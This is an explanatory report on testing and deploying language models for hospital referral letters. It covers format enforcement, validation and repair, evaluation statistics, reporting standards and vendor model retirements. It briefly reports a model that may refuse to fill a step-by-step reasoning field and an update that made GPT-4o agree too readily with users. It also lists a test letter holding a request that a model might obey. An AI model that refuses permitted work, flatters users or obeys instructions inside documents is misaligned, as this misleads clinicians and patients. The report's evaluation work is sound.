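In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four proprietary models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcement caused one severe failure, in GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59 points on mathematics with XML but gained two with JSON.

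Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on hard mathematics, including for Haiku 4.5. The prompt asked for a long JSON record with the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Fan compared this with letting the model reason freely and with having it reason first and then write the JSON.

| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning, then JSON |
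|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 37% | 57% |

Haiku lost points largely because its outputs hit the length limit before reaching the answer. That and the longer schema probably explain why Lee and colleagues saw no such loss. GPT-4o-mini's drop persisted when Fan quadrupled the limit, so the limit does not explain all of the losses. Even Claude Opus 4.7 answered seven fewer of 133 competition questions correctly in JSON.

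In the latest test, from October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and format the same and only switched enforcement on or off. Across ten open-weight models, enforcing the format and permitted values matched or beat unconstrained generation. Most of the gain, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when a puzzle had four names.

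The evidence now suggests that enforcing JSON does little harm in itself, and that making a model reason inside a complicated record does more. Almost all of these tests used mathematics and puzzles, so the size of the effect on referral letters is unknown. A cautious developer would let the model reason before it fills in the urgency field, either in a reasoning mode, where Anthropic does not enforce the format, or in a separate request.

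A short "reason" field before "urgency" might also work, but Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones. If "reason" is optional and "urgency" is required, the model will generate the urgency first, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with its answers. Anthropic also warns that Claude may refuse to fill in a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

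### Checking the output and asking again

Validation and repair works with any model, including one whose host doesn't enforce a format. A program checks the finished output and lists each error, such as "urgency must be routine, urgent or emergency". The tool sends this list back to the model with the original letter and the faulty output, and the model tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the tool passes the case to a person.

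Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested this in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2 9B, all run locally. Each model turned the same 320 invented clinical scenarios into records with diagnostic codes, procedure codes, and medication doses and frequencies. The prompt gave the schema and two examples, and the model could make up to three repairs.

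| Model | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Still invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 99.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 98.4% | 5 |
| Gemma2 9B | 89.4% | 99.1% | 3 |
| All 960 outputs | 89.0% | 99.0% | 10 |

Of the 106 outputs that failed at first, 102 had a value outside a permitted list or a code in the wrong form. Many would make sense to a doctor. One model wrote "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID", and another wrote "CPT_74140" instead of "74140". Constrained decoding could have prevented most of these errors, but Shen did not test it.

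Constrained decoding might have handled one of the ten remaining failures worse than validation did. The model gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which the schema did not allow. The record failed validation, so a person could correct it. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to use a permitted unit, perhaps "mg", and produced a valid record with the wrong dose.

Repair can also introduce false statements. Shen's schema required two fields to be "true", confirming that someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions. If a model correctly answered "false", the program would return an error and prompt the model for a correction. Shen did not measure whether the records were clinically correct, so the 99.0% refers only to format.

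### Why repeated attempts help less than expected

If each attempt at a letter has an independent 10% chance of failing, 0.1% of letters should still fail after three attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same 10% of letters fail every time, retrying doesn't help. Real tools fall between these two cases because some letters are harder than others, and the ones left to retry are mostly the harder ones.

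Shen's results show how much this matters. The middle column applies the initial failure rate of 11% to each new attempt.

| Stage | Failures if attempts were independent | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 106 | 106 |
| After one repair | 12 | 29 |
| After two repairs | 1 | 10 |
| After three repairs | 0 | 10 |

The first repair failed in 27% of cases, more than twice the initial failure rate, even though the model now had a list of its errors. The third repair fixed nothing. Resending the same prompt would probably have done worse, because Shen set the temperature to 0. A higher temperature may not help much either. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, sampled small models three times at each of three temperatures and found that their format failures were stable.

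One or two repair attempts are therefore worthwhile, and they add few model calls. Shen's models averaged only 1.1 to 1.2 calls per scenario. A developer should estimate the final failure rate by running the whole loop on real letters, because multiplying the first failure rate by itself gives far too low a figure.

### JSON, XML or YAML

The notation also affects how often parsing fails. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) asked seven small open-weight models to extract information from about 100 real hospital notes, without a fixed schema or enforcement. An open prompt asked for anything medically relevant, while targeted prompts asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a standard parser could read.

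| Model | JSON, open | XML, open | YAML, open | JSON, targeted | XML, targeted | YAML, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 | 41.1 | 29.9 | 94.4 | 81.6 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83.2 | 43.0 | 52.3 | 99.4 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.3 | 39.3 | 29.0 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 54.2 | 23.4 | 97.8 | 96.9 | 92.2 |
| Mistral 8B | 81.3 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 96.0 | 89.1 | 80.4 |
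| Phi-4 14B | 100.0 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.1 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 97.5 |

JSON was the most reliable notation for every model with both kinds of prompt. The targeted prompts, which asked for less, also narrowed the range of JSON scores across models, from 59.8–100% with the open prompt to 94.4–100%.

Common faults included missing quotation marks around values such as a blood pressure of 128/68, and special characters that the parser misread. Physicians' notes, which are full of compact laboratory results, failed most often with the open prompt. Constrained decoding would prevent these syntax errors, but a model could still repeat the same text endlessly, another common fault, because repeated text inside a field is valid JSON until the output reaches its length limit.

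### How enforcement changes the gap between models

Chavan's main experiment, from September 2026, tested five small open-weight models on 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt, with and without format enforcement. The table shows the results with XGrammar. Content is scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, enforced | Content, unconstrained | Content, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
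| Qwen3 0.6B | 93% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini | 93% | 100% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Enforcing the format with software removed every difference in validity. It also raised the content scores, partly because some models had written prices as text, which counted as wrong until they were forced to write numbers. The test had only 14 fairly simple tasks, so it was unlikely to reveal other differences.

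The remaining errors came from how the models handled the task. When a prompt called for a web search and an email, Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, which the schema allowed because it required just one action. Llama 3.2 1B requested both and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Enforcing the format in software would therefore remove much of the difference between models in tests like Verma's, where code fences caused most failures. Once a referral tool enforces its schema, the choice between models depends mainly on how often each one invents a diagnosis, leaves out a finding or puts a patient in the wrong queue.

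## How should a comparison of models be run?

A hospital can learn how often each candidate model makes these errors only by testing the models on its own letters, because published benchmarks use different prompts and mostly different tasks.

### Choosing the letters

Most of the test letters should be a random sample of recent referrals. Staff who pick letters by hand tend to choose clear, typical ones, so the test underestimates how often a model will fail in the clinic. Letters written for the test can also be too tidy. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies and found that only 102 had used real hospital data.

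A random sample may contain few awkward letters, so the team should add a second set of them. For the referral tool, it could include:

- a letter with too little information to judge urgency
- a letter that mentions a disease only to rule it out
- a routine referral with an emergency symptom in its last paragraph
- a badly scanned letter full of quotation marks and laboratory values
- a letter with a request of its own, such as "please reply in one paragraph", which a model might obey

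A test without emergency cases can miss a whole kind of failure. The models that Weissman and colleagues tested kept to their rule on preventive care but broke it in emergencies. The team should score routine and emergency cases separately, because a combined rate would not show how often a model fails in a normal week.

Defining the awkward letters as those that one model got wrong in a trial biases the comparison against that model. Such a list is also unstable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. Under a single set-up, the measured difficulty of a question had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Averaging over all 32 set-ups raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

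Two clinicians should then independently write the correct output for each letter before seeing any model's output, because a fluent summary may influence what they accept as correct. The team should also record how often the two clinicians disagreed. The rheumatologists in Roberts's triage test initially agreed on only half the cases, and when specialists disagree about a letter, a mismatch with the reference output can hardly be counted as a model error.

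Letters used to write the prompt should not be used to test it. If a developer revises a prompt until 50 letters pass, those passes are poor evidence that other letters will. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, warn that test letters can also influence the prompt indirectly, when someone who has read them writes a prompt to suit them. They cite a study of liver scans that avoided this problem by using 20 fictitious reports to develop the prompt and 140 others to test it. The researchers then repeated the test on 72 genuine reports by 17 radiologists.

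### Fixing the pass rule

The team should write down what counts as a pass before running any model. Suppose models A and B each process 200 letters. A puts code fences around 12 outputs and invents a diagnosis in 2 others, while B uses no code fences and invents a diagnosis in 6. If code fences count as failures, A fails on 14 letters and B on 6. If the tool removes code fences before parsing, A fails on 2 and B still fails on 6. Both rules are defensible, so a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can make either model win.

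The scoring rule should match what the tool will do with the output. If the tool will strip code fences, the test should strip them too. The rule should also separate serious failures, such as an invented diagnosis or an urgency level that is too low, from minor ones, such as a summary two words over its limit, and set the highest acceptable rate of serious failures. If a judge model checks the content constraints, the same judge has to score every candidate.

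The number of letters also needs to be set in advance, because a team that keeps adding letters until its preferred model is ahead will sometimes get that result by luck.

### Counting unreadable outputs

An output that the tool can't read is a failure, because the clinic gets nothing usable from it. If the team excludes these outputs from the calculation, a model can look better by producing them. The table shows invented results for 200 letters.

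| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 152 | 180 |
| Readable but wrong | 8 | 20 |
| Unreadable | 40 | 0 |
| Correct, as a share of readable outputs | 95% | 90% |
| Correct, as a share of all letters | 76% | 90% |

Model A looks better when only readable outputs are counted, but 40 of its outputs, a fifth of the total, were unreadable. Model B is the better choice for a tool without schema enforcement. The team should still report unreadable and wrong outputs separately, because they need different remedies. If schema enforcement made those 40 outputs readable and A got the same share of them right as it did of the others, it would be correct on 95% of all letters.

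*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 600 medical questions, each in five wordings, for a total of 15,000 calls. Meditron-7B, which has medical training but no training in following instructions, scored 2% on questions that called for "yes", "no" or "maybe". The score was a very poor measure of its medical knowledge, because 99% of its replies contained none of the three words.

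Phi-3 Mini is a less clear case. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 48.0% when the prompt contained only the question and its options, and 26.5% when the prompt also told it to answer as a physician, a drop of 43 questions. Across all five wordings, about 105 of its 1,000 replies to these questions (10.5%) had no readable answer. Hariprasad limited replies to 10 tokens, so a model that started by introducing itself as a doctor would run out of space before answering. If most of the 105 unreadable replies came from the physician wording, they could explain much of the drop. Counting them separately for each wording would show whether they did.

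The program that extracts the answers can also make mistakes. Hariprasad's program took the first standalone letter from A to D, so a reply beginning "A patient with this history" would probably count as answer A. Someone on the team should check a sample of the extracted answers against the raw outputs.

Models sometimes return empty replies. In the program-checked half of ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues counted these as failures. Of the 249 empty replies, 246 came from the five proprietary models, about 4% of those models' replies. One reason is that some vendors' services filter certain prompts and return nothing. A hospital should also count empty replies as failures, but record the cause, because it may be able to reword the prompt or ask the vendor about the filter.

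### Testing the service that the tool will use

Testing on a chat website requires no programming, but the results may not apply to a tool that uses the vendor's API (the connection through which programs send requests). As Park and colleagues explain, chat websites can have hidden system prompts and a memory of earlier sessions, and vendors can change both without notice. Each reply also depends on what came before it in the same chat. If a tester pastes 20 letters into one chat, a diagnosis from the third may appear in the summary of the fourth. Through an API, the tester can send each letter as a separate request.

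Many published results come from public chat interfaces. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 159 studies from leading journals and found that at least 55 had used one.

The test should also run on the same host as the tool, because cloud platforms differ in the schema enforcement they offer, and hosts of the same open weights can differ too. It should include the tool's own code for cleaning, validation and retries, so that the team can report failures on the first attempt and after repair. A model that fails more often on the first attempt may fail less often after repair, although each retry adds time and cost.

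### One prompt for all, or one for each?

A hospital that has used one vendor's model for a year will have a prompt full of small corrections for that model's tendencies. If a rival model does worse with the same prompt, the result shows what would happen if the hospital swapped models today and changed nothing else. The rival may not be the weaker model, and finding out what it can do requires a prompt tuned for it.

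Suppose the hospital's current model fails on 3% of letters, while a rival fails on 9% with the current prompt and 2% with a prompt tuned for it. The hospital could reasonably plan to move to the rival, but it shouldn't count on the rival as an emergency replacement until the tuned prompt is ready. The team should report both of the rival's failure rates, because either one alone would lead to a bad decision.

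Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the results. Park and colleagues cite a radiology study in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different outputs. LI-RADS is a standard scale for how suspicious a liver finding is. In Hariprasad's test, which model came first also depended on the wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 licensing exam questions for the four models trained to follow instructions.

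| Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | As a physician | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

Llama beat Mistral by 13 points with the physician wording but lost to it by 7 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. If each model were given its own best wording, Mistral would come first with 50.5%, followed by Phi-3 Mini with 48.0% and Llama with 47.5%.

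Hariprasad concludes that healthcare tools should avoid asking a model to play a doctor. The physician wording did badly in most comparisons, but it gave Llama its best score, 65.0%, on the questions about research abstracts. The models are also small and fairly old. A hospital should therefore test the conclusion on its own prompt.

The best score in each row is also slightly inflated, because it is the highest of five results on the same questions and partly reflects luck. In a fair test, evaluators choose each model's wording using the development letters and then score only that wording on the test letters.

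Each model's prompt has to get the same tuning effort. If a developer spends three weeks on one prompt and an afternoon on another, the comparison partly measures the developer's time. The team could allow each model the same number of revisions, made by the same person using the same development letters. A year of earlier work on the current model's prompt is hard to match, so the fairest approach is to start again from a plain prompt for every model. The team can still test the old prompt for the swap-in figure.

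### Settings

Unequal settings can distort a comparison. In Xu and colleagues' main ranking, the proprietary models had reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models had it off. Turning reasoning on, with no other change, raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. Xu and colleagues published the settings and tested reasoning separately, so a careful reader can allow for the difference.

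The plan was to run the open-weight models at temperature 0 so that others could reproduce the results. But with reasoning on at that temperature, Qwen3.5 9B got stuck repeating itself and used up its 32,000-token limit on 907 of 1,245 tasks. With its developer's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0 and a repetition penalty, this happened on only 2.1% of tasks. Anthropic's models had to run at temperature 1.0 whenever reasoning was on.

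Giving every model the same settings can make one of them perform much worse. It is fairer to use each developer's recommended settings and decide separately how much reasoning to allow. The team could run every model both with and without reasoning, or set a limit on time and cost per letter and compare the models' best results within that limit. The second method suits a clinic better if staff wait for the answer, because reasoning takes time.

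The output limit should also leave room for any reasoning the model writes before the record. If the limit only has room for a short record, the model will run out of tokens and appear to fail to produce valid JSON.

### Repeated runs and temperature zero

On a shared service, the same request often produces different outputs even at temperature 0, where the output should be the same every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In the arithmetic most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

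This affects a referral letter in several steps:

1. The service groups the letter with other users' requests into a batch, to save time.
2. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers.
3. The probabilities of the next token change very slightly.
4. If "urgent" and "routine" are almost tied, the change can reverse their order.
5. The model generates everything after that point from the new choice.

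Rounding alone would not make identical requests produce different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the same batch can give exactly the same result each time. But users can't control which other requests are in their batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs and provides a "system_fingerprint" value that helps users track changes in its system.

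A hospital that runs its own model could use special software that can make outputs identical whatever the batch. Hariprasad assumed that temperature 0 was enough to make outputs repeatable and ran each prompt once. This assumption is safer on a private computer, which handles no other users' requests, than on a cloud service.

The team should run each letter at least three times, preferably on different days, and report both the average failure rate per run, which predicts how many failures the clinic will see, and the share of letters that passed every time. A model with a low average failure rate can still fail many letters at least once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. The top five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly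 on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the prompts in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

That gap may be smaller for referral letters. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved understanding images. But their text questions include 52 prompts with strict prohibitions or formatting rules, much like those in a clinical prompt.

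Two models with the same average can also fail in different ways. Suppose each processes 200 letters three times and fails in 18 of the 600 attempts. Model C fails on the same 6 letters every time, while Model D fails once on each of 18 letters. A single pass through the letters would probably show about 6 failures for either model. With C, the developer can read the 6 letters and look for a cause. Retries are more likely to help with D, but D is harder to monitor because a letter that passes today may fail tomorrow with no change to the model.

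Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemma 2 had the most consistent answers in Hariprasad's test, but on 77 of the 200 licensing exam questions it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. The team shouldn't count a letter as passed because one run out of three was correct, unless the tool itself will run three times and can pick the correct output.

### How many letters are enough?

A model that passes all 300 test letters may still fail on about 1% of letters in use. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of letters gives a quick estimate of this limit.

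The table shows the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, and what that limit would mean for a regional service that handles 2,000 letters a day.

| Letters tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

A test of 300 letters can't rule out twenty invented diagnoses a day. That rate would be unacceptable, although one member of staff may be able to handle twenty late or unreadable records a day. Running the same 300 letters three times isn't equivalent to testing 900 different letters, because the repeats add no new patients or kinds of letter.

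To compare two models, the team should give both the same letters and record each model's result on each letter. Suppose model A fails 8 of 200 letters and model B fails 16, including 4 that both fail. Those 4 letters, and the 180 that both models pass, can't show which model is better. Model A alone fails 4 of the remaining 16 letters, and model B alone fails 12.

If the models were equally good, each of these 16 letters would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 12. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, and 2,517 of them have four heads or fewer. Doubling this to include an equally uneven split in the other direction gives the p-value:

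p = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. By the common threshold of 0.05, the test has not shown that A is better, even though B failed twice as often, nor has it shown that the two are equal. If 400 letters gave the same proportions, with 8 letters that only A failed and 24 that only B failed, p would be about 0.007.

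The number of letters that both models fail matters as much as each model's total. In each row of the next table, model A fails 8 of 200 letters and model B fails 16.

| Failures in common | A alone | B alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |

In the last row, A passed every letter that B passed and 8 more, which is fairly strong evidence. A team that kept only the totals couldn't tell these three results apart.

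Hariprasad's results show how uncertain a comparison on 200 cases can be. Llama 3.2 beat Gemma 2 by nine points on the licensing exam questions, 49.0% to 40.0%, but the McNemar test still gave a p-value of 0.051. The study also reports 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number. Even if there were no real differences, about two of the 36 p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. A hospital that compares five models has ten pairs to test, so it should use a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 divided by ten, or 0.005. Alternatively, the hospital could name the one comparison that matters most before the test starts.

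If the difference between two models remains unclear, the team shouldn't treat the one with slightly fewer failures as proven better. It can test more letters or choose on cost, privacy or ease of replacement.

### What to record and report

The team should keep a record of the exact set-up with the results. Without one, nobody can tell later whether a rise in failures came from the model, the prompt or the letters. A record for one model might look like this:

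```
Model version: gpt-5.5-2026-04-23
Host: OpenAI API
Dates of test: 2 to 4 December 2026
Reasoning effort: medium
Temperature: cannot be set
Output limit: 4,000 tokens
Schema: referral schema 3, enforced
System prompt: referral prompt 12 (full text attached)
Runs per letter: 3
Retries: up to 2 after a failed check
```

The team should save every raw output so that it can rescore them if it finds a fault in the checking program. For an open-weight model, it should also record the source of the weights, the exact release, any compression or other changes, and the hardware.

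A model's name is not precise enough to identify the version tested. Park and colleagues point out that "gpt-4o" on a website could mean any of three versions, from May, August or November 2024. If the exact version is hidden, the date of the test at least narrows the possibilities.

Guidelines for medical studies require much of the same information. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist by Park and colleagues, covers studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Its 2025 update has eight categories: the model's identity, how the researchers accessed it, the type of input, any adaptation, how they developed the prompt, how they submitted it, how they handled randomness, and whether the test data were independent. Authors should give the full prompt in a form others can copy and run, and state how many times they ran each case and how they combined the answers.

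*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its 19 main items and 50 subitems cover a paper from title to discussion, though some apply only to certain kinds of study. Authors should report the model's version, the settings, how they designed the prompt and the data they used to design it. Evaluations of proprietary models should also give the date on which the model produced the outputs. Authors should report results on measures chosen in advance and, where people judged the outputs, describe the judges' qualifications and how far they agreed. Neither guideline sets a pass mark or a number of cases to test.

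Published studies often omit these details. The table shows the percentage of studies that reported each one, according to two reviews. Neither review covers studies published after 2024.

| Detail | Ko and colleagues, 159 studies in leading journals | Suh and colleagues, 246 radiology studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 100 | 100 |
| Version | 96.9 | 27.6 |
| Date of use | 50.9 | 35.8 |
| Full prompt | 49.1 | 41.1 |
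| Number of attempts | 15.7 | 22.8 |

The large difference in the second row probably comes from what each team accepted as a version. Suh and colleagues required the exact version, while Ko and colleagues seem to have accepted a general name such as "GPT-4". The conference poster *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models*, by Hanauer, Chen and Zheng, reports a third count that falls between these two. Of the 173 clinical studies it included from a February 2024 search, 42% gave neither a version number nor a date of use, and 18% named the model only as "ChatGPT".

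Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after the publication of TRIPOD-LLM in July 2024. Reporting of versions, dates and settings did not improve significantly, and the share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about the guideline's effect, because the later studies were all published within about five months of it, when many authors had probably already finished their work.

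*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a small review from 2026, gives little sign that reporting has improved. None of the eight cancer chatbot studies it covers published its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models. Mese and colleagues (2026) have published a newer checklist, REFINE, with an online version to make it easier to use.

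## What happens to a tool when its model is updated or retired?

A hospital's test results apply to one model version on one host, and only while the service behaves as it did during testing. The results can stop applying if the vendor points an alias at a new version, changes how it runs a fixed version, or retires the version.

### What the owner can notice

Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A referral tool that used this alias would have run on three models in the first five months of the year, with no error and no change to its own code. The owner could have learned of each switch from Google's change log, or from the tool's records if the service returned the model's exact name with each reply and the tool stored it. Otherwise the first sign would have been a change in the outputs, such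 as more code fences or fewer letters marked urgent.

A change to a fixed version is harder to notice because the name stays the same. The weights also stay the same, but the vendor may alter the safety filters or other software around them. Usually the outputs are the only evidence. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites a method called fingerprinting, in which testers ask a service trivial questions and compare the spread of its answers with that of known models. Testers have used it to find services with a proprietary brand name whose answers matched those of an open-weight model.

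A retirement is normally obvious, because requests fail and the tool stops. But Google now sends requests for some retired models to a newer one. On 8 October 2026, it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks, and the change log contains no earlier warning. A developer who had chosen "gemini-3.7-flash" over an alias to avoid unexpected changes got a different model anyway. A date in the name doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same either. In May 2025, Google pointed "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" at a version released on 6 May.

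| Event | What the tool gets | What the owner can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor moves an alias | Answers from a new version | An entry in the change log, perhaps a new model name in the replies, different outputs |
| The vendor runs a fixed version differently | Answers from the same version | Different outputs |
| The vendor retires a version and rejects requests | An error | The error, unless the tool's code hides it |
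| The vendor retires a version and reroutes requests | Answers from another model | The same signs as when an alias moves |

### Evidence that updates change behaviour

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the first well-known demonstration that a model's behavior can change when it is updated. They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In a test of 50 easy programming problems, an answer counted as a success only if the code ran exactly as the model returned it. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put code fences around its programs.

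In a second test, GPT-4 had to judge whether numbers were prime. The first draft of the paper reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, and many readers concluded that the model had become less capable. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer. They made a similar objection to the programming test, which had not checked whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and the drop was smaller, from 84% to 51%. When they removed the code fences from the programming answers, the June version's programs did better than the March version's.

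The critics were right that the results did not show a loss of ability, but a change in format can still break a clinical tool. A parser that worked in March would have failed on the code fences in June.

*On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Reese, Danis and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two versions of GPT-4 on 75 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers gave each version the opening account of each patient and asked for possible diagnoses. An answer counted as fully correct if the actual diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list. The March version gave 29 fully correct answers (38.7%) and the June version 19 (25.3%).

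The update may not explain the whole drop. Reese and colleagues did not test how much a single version's answers vary between runs. In another part of the paper, the June version got only 16 of the 75 cases right with the same kind of prompt, partly because the service failed to process one case. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many cases both versions got right, which the totals do not show. The exact McNemar test from the previous section gives a p-value of 0.002 if the March version solved every case that the June version did, and about 0.19 if the two versions solved entirely different cases.

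In 2024, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 the same 102 questions about bowel disease on day 0, day 15 and day 180, each in a new chat (*Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, 2025). The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Questions | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 180 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 true-or-false | 47 | 47 | 50 | 0.862 |
| 51 multiple-choice | 46 | 47 | 43 | 0.471 |

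The two changes went in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. Individual answers were less stable than the totals. Four answers went from right to wrong in the first 15 days, and seven more did in the next 165. If steady drift were the main cause, the second interval, which was eleven times as long, should have produced far more changes than the first. The model's ordinary randomness more likely explains most of them, though Ozturk and colleagues could not rule out unannounced updates. They would have had to ask each question several times on the same day to separate the two causes.

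A total score can also rise while the results that matter most get worse. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) tested two releases of Claude 3.5, which it labels July and October 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Part of the test | Questions | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated research questions | 1,000 | 33.1 | 50.3 |
| Swedish doctors' exam | 535 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
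| Emergency medicine | 464 | 94.6 | 90.7 |
| General medicine | 666 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| Whole test | 2,665 | 69.7 | 75.2 |

The October release scored 5.5 points higher overall, but it got 43 emergency medicine questions wrong, up from 25. The overall gain came almost entirely from the translated research questions, which Moëll and colleagues consider the least reliable part of the test. Formatting errors may explain some of the additional wrong answers in emergency medicine. The team rejected any answer that did not exactly match the required format, and the most common formatting error across all models was a missing option label such as "a)". The paper does not separate formatting errors from medical errors for each release.

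Moëll and colleagues also warn about opaque updates to chat websites. They cite one that made GPT-4o agree too readily with users. Such a model might endorse a patient's wrong guess about a symptom. The fault appeared in ChatGPT but never in OpenAI's API.

### How much notice vendors give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it blocks new users one month before the retirement date. For the Gemini API, according to Kim, Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for stable models and gives at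 least two weeks' notice for previews.

The table lists some recent and coming retirements. The Gemini dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

| Model | Notice in days | Last date | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1 | 184 | 23 October 2026 | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 | 30 November 2026 | Fail |
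| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 1 December 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| GPT-5, o3 | 183 | 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 | 15 December 2026 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 92 | 14 January 2027 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| GPT-5.1 | 182 | 1 April 2027 | Fail |

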